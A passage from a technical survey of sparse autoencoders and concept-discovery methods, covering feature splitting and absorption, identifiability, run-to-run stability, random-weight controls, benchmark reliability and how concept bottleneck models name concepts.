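In Bricken and colleagues' test, one of the researchers scored how interpretable latents and neurons were without knowing which were which. The examples covered the whole range of activation strengths, since many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept if one sees only their strongest examples. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and the researchers regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. Scores from one team member are weak evidence by themselves, but a language model also did much better with latents when it wrote descriptions and used them to predict new activations.

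One of their latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent. Among tokens that activate it strongly, 98% are Arabic script. In a random sample, however, it did not respond to five instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", and a second Arabic latent was active at exactly those places.

One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to both text mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Claude 3 Opus predicted the activations of 100 random latents significantly better than those of 100 random neurons.

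Claude could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even with a dictionary of 34 million latents. They found that whether a concept gets its own latent depends mainly on how often the concept occurs, and estimated that finding a latent for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion working latents. When a concept has no latent of its own, several broader latents can still describe it together. For example, "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" would be enough to pick out New York City.

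Large dictionaries also waste space on dead latents, which never activate. About 65% of the latents were dead in the 34-million-latent dictionary, compared with 2% in the 1-million-latent one. Gao and colleagues kept the share to 7% in their GPT-4 dictionary by starting the encoder and decoder with matching weights and adding a loss term that trained the dead latents.

Researchers also train autoencoders on image models, such as the ResNet-50 in Kůr and colleagues' tests.

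### When one concept becomes several latents

As a dictionary grows, a latent for a general concept is often replaced by several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three, and their dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven.

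Splitting can reveal real distinctions. One of Bricken and colleagues' latents responds to "the" in mathematical writing and makes words like "denominator" more likely to come next. In a larger dictionary, a narrower latent responds to "the" in writing about machine learning, makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and describes the model's predictions more precisely.

Someone who uses a single latent to detect a concept can miss some of its instances. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens beginning with a lower-case "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L". A user who found only the first and named it "starts with L" would miss every token beginning with a capital "L". The user can fix this by finding both latents and treating the concept as present if either is active. This is harder when there are more latents,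 especially if the user doesn't know how many there are.

### When a general latent has holes

Chanin and colleagues also found a less visible problem, which they call feature absorption. A latent in an autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect tokens that start with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", although the model could spell the word. A latent that responds to variants of "short" was active instead.

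This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions *s* and *w* of length 1, and the activation for "short" is *s* + *w*. With one latent for each direction, both at strength 1, the penalty is 2λ. A single latent with a direction of length 1 along *s* + *w* can rebuild the same activation at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The autoencoder therefore gets a lower loss if the "short" latent includes the S direction and the general "starts with S" latent stays off. Because encoder weights are separate from decoder directions, the general latent can learn to switch off whenever "short" is present. In a TopK autoencoder, using one latent instead of two frees one of the *k* places for another latent.

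This happens whenever a specific concept always comes with a more general one. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated it with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the second occurred only together with the first, the latent for the first stopped responding if both were present, but still responded if the first occurred alone. An autoencoder can also use fewer active latents by combining independent concepts, learning "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle".

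To locate the model's information about the first letter of "short", the researchers removed latents one at a time and measured how strongly the model still favoured S over other letters. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. They then took the S direction out of that latent, leaving the rest in place, and repeated the test. Removing the latent now made no significant difference, so its S component had caused the effect.

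They measured how common the problem is with a probe trained on annotated first letters. They looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents for that letter were inactive. They counted a token as a case of absorption if removing one other latent affected the spelling far more than removing any other, and that latent's direction partly matched the probe's. This method probably undercounts absorption, because it misses cases in which several latents share the information or the main latents are only weakened. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was worse in larger and sparser dictionaries, and no choice of size or sparsity eliminated it.

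Absorption is more dangerous than splitting for someone who trusts the latent, because it is harder to notice. Every example that strongly activates the S latent does start with S, so the name seems right. The latent fails to activate only on particular S words, and a user can't discover which ones by looking at texts where it is active. Finding them takes independent examples of the concept, such as annotated ones, which concept discovery was supposed to make unnecessary. The misses are also systematic, so a deception latent with the same problem might miss one kind of deception every time, however long someone monitored it. Switching the latent off to remove the concept would fail in the same cases.

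### Designs that keep the general concept

Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, tackle both problems by changing the loss. The latents have a fixed order, and the autoencoder must rebuild each activation several times: from the first 2,048 latents alone, then from the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Training minimises the sum of the errors,

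‖*h* − *ĥ*(first 2,048)‖² + ‖*h* − *ĥ*(first 6,144)‖² + … + ‖*h* − *ĥ*(all)‖².

Suppose the general latent, for "starts with S", is in the first group and the specific latent, for "short", is in a later group. The first group has to rebuild *s* + *w* without the specific latent. The squared error is 1 if the general latent is active, because only *w* is missing, and 2 if it's off. Training therefore favors a general latent that responds to "short", and the specific latent can add only what makes the word different from other S words.

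With an average of 40 active latents per token in Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. It needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. It also did better than all six alternative designs on tests that remove one concept and check whether others remain. Its latents were about as easy for a language model to describe as BatchTopK's.

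The Matryoshka version explained only slightly less of the variance (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train, which is a good trade for anyone who wants a detector. The first-letter task is a convenient test because everyone knows the right answers, but it doesn't show that absorption is equally rare for concepts such as deception, where nobody has a complete list of cases. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training also doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents appear in every training run or at every sparsity level.

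A detector can also fail by responding to one wording and missing another. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the latents active on the original were still active. In TopK autoencoders for GPT-2, rare latents stayed active 64.5% of the time when *k* was 32, but only 49.7% when it was 128. Dictionary size made little difference. A larger *k* leaves room for more latents, but it also produces many nearly equal scores around the cutoff, where a slight change in wording is enough to push a latent out.

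Reconstruction improved as *k* grew, so choosing *k* by reconstruction error alone would have produced less reliable detectors. The researchers added a training objective so that a latent that is active on the original text still ranks above its closest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the survival rate of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points on new texts, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. A survival rate of 100% wouldn't necessarily be the right target, because some rare latents may represent the wording itself and should switch off when it changes.

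## Whether the discovered concepts are really there

Chanin and colleagues could detect absorption because everyone knows which letter a word starts with. Most discovered concepts can't be checked against known answers in this way. Discovery algorithms return candidates from almost any data, and many others may fit as well as a convincing one. Mathematical proofs can show when only one answer is consistent with the data. To test real algorithms, researchers plant known concepts in artificial data, repeat the training from a different random start, or randomise part of the system and check whether the scores fall.

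### When only one set of concepts fits

Suppose *K* underlying concepts with strengths *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*_K) produce each input, and an algorithm returns *K* values *ẑ*. The concepts are identifiable if every solution that meets the algorithm's criteria has the form

*ẑ* = *PSz*,

where *S* multiplies each strength by a nonzero constant and *P* changes their order. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, applied this definition to concept discovery. Order and scale are harmless, since it doesn't matter whether beak length comes first or second, or whether its unit is inches or centimetres. Mixing does matter. If one value is beak length plus wingspan, no change of order or scale will separate them.

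Leemann and colleagues describe a classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, because most of the jack-o'-lanterns in its training data had dark backgrounds. Someone inspecting the classifier can find this mistake if darkness has its own direction, but could miss it if a single direction blends darkness with pumpkins.

### Why data alone can't settle it

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no algorithm can separate the underlying factors of arbitrary data from the data alone. Their argument runs as follows:

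1. Two or more statistically independent factors *z* exist, and some process *g* turns them into observations, such as images.
2. There are infinitely many reversible functions *f* that mix the factors completely but leave their joint distribution unchanged. Changing any one entry of *z* changes every entry of *f*(*z*).
3. A second process could start from the mixed factors *f*(*z*), undo the mixing, and then apply *g*. Its observations would have exactly the same distribution.
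4. An algorithm that receives only observations can't tell which process produced them, so it gives the same answer for both.
5. An answer that separates the first set of factors mixes the second set, and vice versa. The answer is therefore wrong for at least one of the two processes.

The second step is the least obvious, but two Gaussian factors are enough to illustrate it. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

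*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2.

Both new values have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent, so *u*₁ and *u*₂ are again independent standard Gaussians. On a plot, the points form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. If *z*₁ is an object's size and *z*₂ its brightness, then *u*₁ is a blend of size and brightness, and we cannot tell from any amount of data which pair is the original.

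Discovery may still be possible despite the theorem. Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may have structure that an algorithm can exploit, but someone has to assume that structure. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without annotations.

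### Assumptions that break the tie

Factors can be easier to identify if they aren't Gaussian. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, their values fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. When the rotated value *u*₁ is close to √2, *u*₂ has to be close to 0, so the two aren't independent. Independent component analysis looks for directions along which the values are independent. Leemann and colleagues show that it identifies the concepts if they are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and each activation is a linear mixture of them. Principal component analysis doesn't need the concepts to be independent, but they must be uncorrelated, their variances must differ, and their directions must be at right angles.

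Linearity is essential here. Without it, one could convert each uniform value into a Gaussian one, rotate the pair, and convert back. This would give two independent uniform values that each mix both originals. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues therefore covers uniform factors too.

Many real concepts, such as jack-o'-lanterns and dark backgrounds, are not independent. To find such concepts, Leemann and colleagues use how each one affects an image's pixels. A bird's head and wings, for example, occupy different pixels, so a small change to one doesn't affect the other's pixels. Their algorithm looks for directions whose gradients fall on separate pixels, and a less strict version requires only that the gradients be orthogonal. Both can identify correlated or Gaussian concepts, provided that image changes that none of the concepts could cause don't affect the network's output. In experiments,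 these methods aligned with the true concepts up to 29% better than competing ones. The strict version wouldn't suit a concept like lighting, which affects nearly every pixel.

For language models, Goyal and colleagues use the model's behaviour to choose between otherwise equivalent coordinate systems. In their running example, a model is given a short biography and answers whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It tends to answer yes for lawyers and no for painters. For middle-income jobs such as accountant, it answers yes more often for men. Changing only the gender is enough to shift the model's behaviour on a female accountant to its behaviour on male accountants, and changing only the occupation is enough to shift its behaviour on a painter to its behaviour on lawyers. In rotated coordinates, each of these shifts would require changing both values. The method therefore looks for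 coordinates in which changing one value at a time is enough.

Their proof assumes that, for each concept, there is a pair of behaviours between which only that concept has to change, and that the concepts affect the log-probabilities of the behaviours linearly. On artificial data with two linearly mixed concepts, the recovered values correlated 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.76 for the better of two baselines without the constraint. Both methods kept all the information about the concepts, so they differed only in how they divided it up. With three concepts and the most complicated mixing, the gap narrowed, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.86. The researchers built this data to satisfy their assumption, and they acknowledge that nobody can verify the assumption for a real model.

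Sparse autoencoders also assume that few concepts are active at once. Suppose only the first of two concepts is active, at strength 1. A dictionary with the right directions needs one latent at strength 1 to rebuild the activation. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees needs two latents, each at strength 0.71, which raises the sparsity penalty from λ to 1.41λ. Here the penalty favours the right dictionary, but it can also favour a wrong one, as in absorption. Theory offers few guarantees for large dictionaries, so researchers have tested these dictionaries.

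### Planting 3,200 known concepts

Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active latents, two numbers that nobody knows for a real model. They then compared each true direction with the nearest latent using cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles.

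When all the concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 concepts had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. Since TopK succeeded, the data must have contained enough information to recover the concepts. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

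They then varied how often concepts appeared, as happens in language, from about 1 in 16 samples for the most common to about 1 in 300,000 for the rarest. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the concepts and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered concepts were among the most common. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions aren't the ones that produced them.

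These numbers may not carry over to language models. The number of active concepts here was a fifth of the number of dimensions. For an autoencoder that uses 160 latents at a time on Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations, the ratio is about 7%, so there should be less interference if the number of latents is a fair guide to the number of active concepts. But the artificial concepts occurred independently, while real ones are correlated, which may make recovery harder. TopK again did best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated concepts. With 20 active latents, its average similarity to the true directions was 0.64, compared with 0.32 for BatchTopK.

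### Different runs, different concepts

The true directions in a real model are unknown, but researchers can at least check whether an algorithm finds the same directions each time it is run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. They matched latents one-to-one between runs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

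By this standard, two runs on the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two runs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a run appeared in none of the others.

Some of the latents without a partner were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.87 out of 1), yet its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but a single run evidently misses some concepts that people would understand. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat it as the list of concepts the model uses.

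Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. Although more active latents can improve reconstruction, Huang and colleagues found that they also make rare latents less reliable when a text is paraphrased.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent in one run had a close match in the others. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Around half the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models and dictionary sizes differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

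The stable latents also contributed more to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The researchers removed random sets of stable latents, and sets of unstable ones four times as large to make up for their rarity. Removing the unstable ones did much less damage to both. Unstable latents mostly responded to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their machine-written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

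The unstable latents also reflected something real, since together those from one run covered much the same region of activation space as those from another. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 concepts in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions lying in a single plane. Different runs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Each run found the plane but divided it differently, much as one can rotate two Gaussian factors without changing their distribution. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

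Agreement between runs doesn't prove a concept is right. Principal component analysis returns the same directions every time on the same data, even when those directions contrast two concepts a person would want to keep separate. Absorption could also recur in every run, since it comes from the sparsity penalty rather than the starting weights. ReLU autoencoders were far more stable than TopK ones, with only 0.3% of latents in the unstable group, but they explained 83% of the variance, while TopK autoencoders explained 89% at a similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues largely avoided this trade-off by building a new dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often across many runs. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary.

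### No natural size for a dictionary

Even if every run found the same concepts, those concepts would still depend on how many latents the researcher chose. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a large enough dictionary would yield a unique and complete set of indivisible concepts.

To test whether a GPT-2 dictionary of 768 latents was complete, they added latents to it one at a time from a dictionary of 1,536. Some increased the reconstruction error because they repeated what the smaller dictionary already contained. Others reduced it, so they must have supplied something that was missing. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure" and had no counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match there.

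To see whether latents could be divided, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It split the direction for "Einstein" into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

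As with "red triangle", training an autoencoder to use few active latents favours such compounds, and a larger dictionary has more room for them. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts often leave out much of the original. GPT-2 also may not process "Einstein" in pieces, even though it can be divided.

Leask and colleagues still recommend using sparse autoencoders, but suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This helps someone who wants a good detector for a particular concept, but not someone who needs a complete inventory of a model's concepts, for instance to show that it has none of a certain kind.

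### Autoencoders with random parts

If a test measures whether an autoencoder has learned a model's concepts, an autoencoder that can't learn them should do badly. Korznikov and colleagues built three controls on this principle:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction stays at a random starting value. The encoder still learns when each latent should be active.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what a latent responds to stay random. The autoencoder learns only the threshold for activation and the directions.
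- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but their cosine similarity to their random starting values must stay at 0.8 or above.

The best controls scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders. On interpretability, measured by how accurately a language model can use a latent's description to predict which texts activate it, the controls scored 0.87 and the trained autoencoders 0.90. On probing, which tests how well the most suitable latent detects a known concept such as sentiment, the controls scored 0.69 and the trained autoencoders 0.72. On causal editing, which tests whether swapping latents can make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken in Paris, the controls scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72.

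However, these figures take the best control for each test, and no single control did well on everything. The full results for BatchTopK autoencoders in the middle of Gemma-2-2B look less even:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
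| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would get 0 for the first and 1 for the second, or 0.5 overall, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is poor. In a later layer of the same model, the trained autoencoders scored 0.51 and all the controls scored between 0.49 and 0.51. We can learn little about the controls from that tie, because neither they nor the trained autoencoders passed the test.

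Across all models and layers, trained autoencoders did significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The controls are also less random than they sound. Interpretability and probing depend on when a latent is active, and the encoder can still learn that when the decoder is frozen. The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a lot. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still reach 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that start, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This is possible even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the decoder's directions have practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with any given concept. The frozen encoder is the strictest control of what latents respond to, and only about 30% of its latents scored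 above 0.7 for interpretability.

The near-ties show that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. Among 73,728 latents, one will often match a concept like sentiment by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and suggest that anyone proposing a new design should report the same controls.

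### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model and trained the autoencoder normally. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they used the model as it was before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar magnitude, and either randomised or kept the weights that turn each token into a vector.

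In the larger models, latents from the random networks were about as easy to describe as latents from the trained ones. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a further control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector.

The likely reason is that text already has a sparse structure. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and has a clear meaning. A random network still turns it into a recognisable vector, so an autoencoder can devote a latent to it and a language model can describe that latent. The description would be accurate, but it would not describe anything the network had learned. Heap and colleagues add that a random network does perform a simple computation by preserving the structure of its input, and that an autoencoder might be capturing that computation correctly.

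They did find a difference in how many different tokens each latent responded to. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. Random and trained models were also easier to tell apart when they were small, and Bricken and colleagues had seen a clear difference in their one-layer model.

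Gerasimov and colleagues give a stronger reply. When they trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, descriptions of the latents could still score highly, but the share of latents that reappeared across runs fell sharply. On the trained GPT-2, a large share reappeared even under stricter definitions of a match. So the stable latents in GPT-2 depend on what the model learned, although this doesn't show that each one corresponds to a single concept.

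### How far to trust the benchmarks

Researchers usually use SAEBench to compare autoencoders. It is a set of tests that includes probing, interpretability and editing tests like those described above. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked whether the tests give the same result when repeated, whether scores improve as an autoencoder trains, and whether autoencoders get higher scores when they recover known concepts better.

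Two tests failed badly. One trains a classifier on data where two concepts always coincide, such as being a doctor and being male, and measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the latents tied to the unwanted concept. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on this test. With 500 latents removed, better dictionaries tended to score worse (correlation −0.64). The other test removes latents tied to one class and checks whether the damage stays within that class. With 500 latents removed, its scores fell as training went on. Chanin recommends abandoning both tests.

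The remaining tests are better, but too noisy to detect small differences. When Chanin repeated the one-latent probing test on a single autoencoder, the scores varied so much that two individual results would have to differ by about 0.035 to be distinguishable. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 between their trained autoencoder and their best control, in the same layer of the same model. They averaged three runs, which makes smaller gaps detectable, but this one still wasn't statistically significant. The trained autoencoder might therefore have a modest real advantage on probing.

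Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka autoencoders three times each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different design scored best in each repetition. Probing with 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable test of concept quality.

On the artificial data, probing scores rose with the recovery of known concepts (correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the dictionary had room to represent). This somewhat supports using probing to evaluate dictionaries, even though random controls also score well. Probing is less useful for telling good dictionaries apart. When the probe could use 16 latents, nearly all the trained autoencoders scored above 99% on single concepts, while their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't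 check interpretability scores on this data, because artificial concepts have no meaning for a language model to describe.

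## How discovered concepts are named and how names are scored

Korznikov and colleagues' random controls did well on interpretability scores that measure how accurately a name predicts when a concept is active. These scores depend on where the names come from. Researchers can start with a list of named concepts and train a model to detect each one, or they can discover the concepts first and then look for words that fit.

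### Starting with the names

Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn a trained image classifier into a bottleneck model without any human annotations. Their method has four steps:

1. The language model GPT-3 lists the most important features of each class, the things usually seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Filters remove concepts that are longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name or to another concept, or absent from the training images according to CLIP.
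2. CLIP turns each image and each concept into vectors. The dot product of the two vectors takes the place of an annotation.
3. For each concept, the method learns a direction in the classifier's activations, so that the images that activate it most are also the ones CLIP scores highest. A last filter drops concepts for which this fails.
4. A linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept values, using only 25 to 35 concepts per class.

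In the third step, the method compares the activations along the direction with CLIP's scores for the concept. It rescales each list to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubes every entry, and computes the cosine similarity between the two lists. After cubing, an image three standard deviations above the mean has a value of 27 and an image one standard deviation above it has a value of 1, so the strongest examples largely determine the similarity.

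GPT-3 proposed 177 concepts for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 142 remained after filtering. The filters removed "a cat", because it would have explained the answer "cat" with itself, and "a coffee mug", because the model couldn't learn it well enough. On ImageNet, the bottleneck model was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the standard classifier. On birds, the figures were 74.3% and 76.7%.

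*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, which relies on CLIP even more heavily. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and a second model splits them into short phrases. For each class, an algorithm then picks phrases (50 by default) that CLIP associates with few other classes and that together cover the rest of the candidates. CLIP's scores for these phrases are the concept values. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63% accuracy on 11 datasets, while a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors averaged 52%. With all the training data, LaBo averaged 85.7% and the linear classifier 87.4%.

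The phrases matched the images much less well than these accuracies suggest. Yang and colleagues showed people the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for a phrase and asked which ones it described. On average, people chose only 14% of the images, compared with 22.5% for phrases picked at random from GPT-3's candidates. The researchers suspect that selecting for distinctive phrases produces more specific ones, which CLIP recognises less reliably. Some of the datasets also have very small images, which made the task harder for people.

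Some of the names describe properties that a photo cannot show. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) reports that, for birds, the filtered label-free list included "a Mohs hardness of 10" and LaBo's filtered list included a phrase about being named after the painter Grandma Moses.

Later methods try to tie each concept to a region of the image. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) uses an object detector to draw a box around whatever matches each phrase. It turns boxes above a confidence threshold into yes-or-no annotations and drops phrases that never get such a box. The list for birds still contained "a loud caw" and "a trackpad or mouse", a sound and an irrelevant object that this filter should have removed. The detector had evidently drawn a confident box for each of them somewhere in the bird photographs.

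### When random words do as well

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, replaced GPT-3's phrases with random strings of one to five English words. With 512 phrases, which is also the number of entries in each CLIP vector, random strings gave the same bird classification accuracy as GPT-3's phrases, but with 64 they did far worse.

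Meaningless phrases can preserve all the information in an image's vector, just as the sum and difference of two concept amounts preserved both amounts in the three-patch example. If the vector has two entries and two such phrases have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the final layer can recover both entries and classify as well as it would without the bottleneck. This is an extreme case of leakage, in which concept values carry information about the answer beyond the meaning of the concepts' names.

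Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version. Take any linear classifier with weights *w* on *d*-dimensional activations, and let a second classifier imitate it using only the values of *k* random directions. The expected squared error of the imitation is at most

λ(1 − *k*/*d*)‖*w*‖² if *k* is less than *d*, and 0 otherwise,

where λ is the largest variance of the activations along any direction. With 50 phrases for each of 200 species, LaBo has 10,000 concepts for birds, which is far more than the number of dimensions.

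They therefore recommend comparing models that use only a few concepts per class. With an average of five, the accuracies were:

| Dataset and underlying network | Random directions | Label-free | LaBo | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 42.0% | 60.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | not applicable | 75.8% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 24.3% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | not applicable | 73.2% |

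Under this limit, meaningful concepts usually beat random directions by a wide margin. The exception is the second row, where random directions beat the label-free model by 15 points. The label-free model's ResNet-18 had already learned to recognise these bird species, so almost any direction in its activations probably carries some information about the species. Limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage but doesn't rule it out, so random directions in the same network are a better baseline than guessing.

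Using many concepts and displaying only the top five doesn't solve the problem either. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class, 49% of the label-free model's answers on birds changed, as did 81% of LaBo's. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) instead arranges the classes in a tree and gives each fork its own small set of concepts, so a prediction depends mainly on the concepts along one path.

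Random words also do well when there is no final layer to make use of them. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a text for each class, such as "a photo of a waffle". Adding descriptions by GPT-3, such as "which has a round shape", and averaging over them raised accuracy on eight datasets from 57.3% to 58.6%. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, got the same 58.6% with random words and characters instead. The class name appears in every version of the text, so most of the gain seems to come from averaging over many wordings. Meaning can still help, since adding just a broad category, such as "food", raised accuracy to 59.0%, partly by clarifying ambiguous class names.

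These controls show that high accuracy is no evidence that GPT-3's names are right. The names may still be right, but researchers have to test them separately.

### Finding the concept first

CLIP can also name concepts that have already been discovered. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one such method, CLIP-Dissect, which runs a set of images through the network and records how strongly each one activates a given neuron or latent. The method also uses CLIP to score every image against every entry in a word list, and it picks the word whose scores are most similar to the activations. In discover-then-name bottleneck models, a sparse autoencoder finds the concepts, CLIP then picks a word for each, and a linear layer learns to predict the class from the concepts.

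Oikarinen and colleagues measured the accuracy of CLIP-Dissect on the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each neuron stands for a known class. With ImageNet photographs and the class names as the word list, the best version named 95% of the neurons correctly. With the small photographs of CIFAR-100, it named only 46% correctly, so accuracy depends heavily on the choice of images. Both tests were easier than real use because the right answer was always on the list. When the list has no good word for a discovered concept, CLIP-Dissect still assigns the nearest one.

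A language model can name a concept without choosing from a list. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and propose a short explanation. OpenAI published an explanation and a score for every neuron in GPT-2. It acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people.

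Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to sparse autoencoders. They recorded the latents' activations on 10 million tokens of text. For each latent, they showed Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent was active, with the active tokens highlighted and their activation strengths listed. They estimated the cost at $200 per million latents.

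The name depends on which passages the model is given. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest passages tends to produce short, specific names that don't fit the weaker ones. Sampling evenly from ten bands of strength can instead produce a name too broad to be useful.

Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, found a similar problem with images of tissue samples. One latent responded to unusually pale staining, but the images that activated it most could be empty slides, which are pale only because they have no tissue. For tissue and satellite images, examples with moderately strong activation led to better names than those with the strongest activation. Showing the naming model random images that did not activate the concept also helped.

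### What each score rewards

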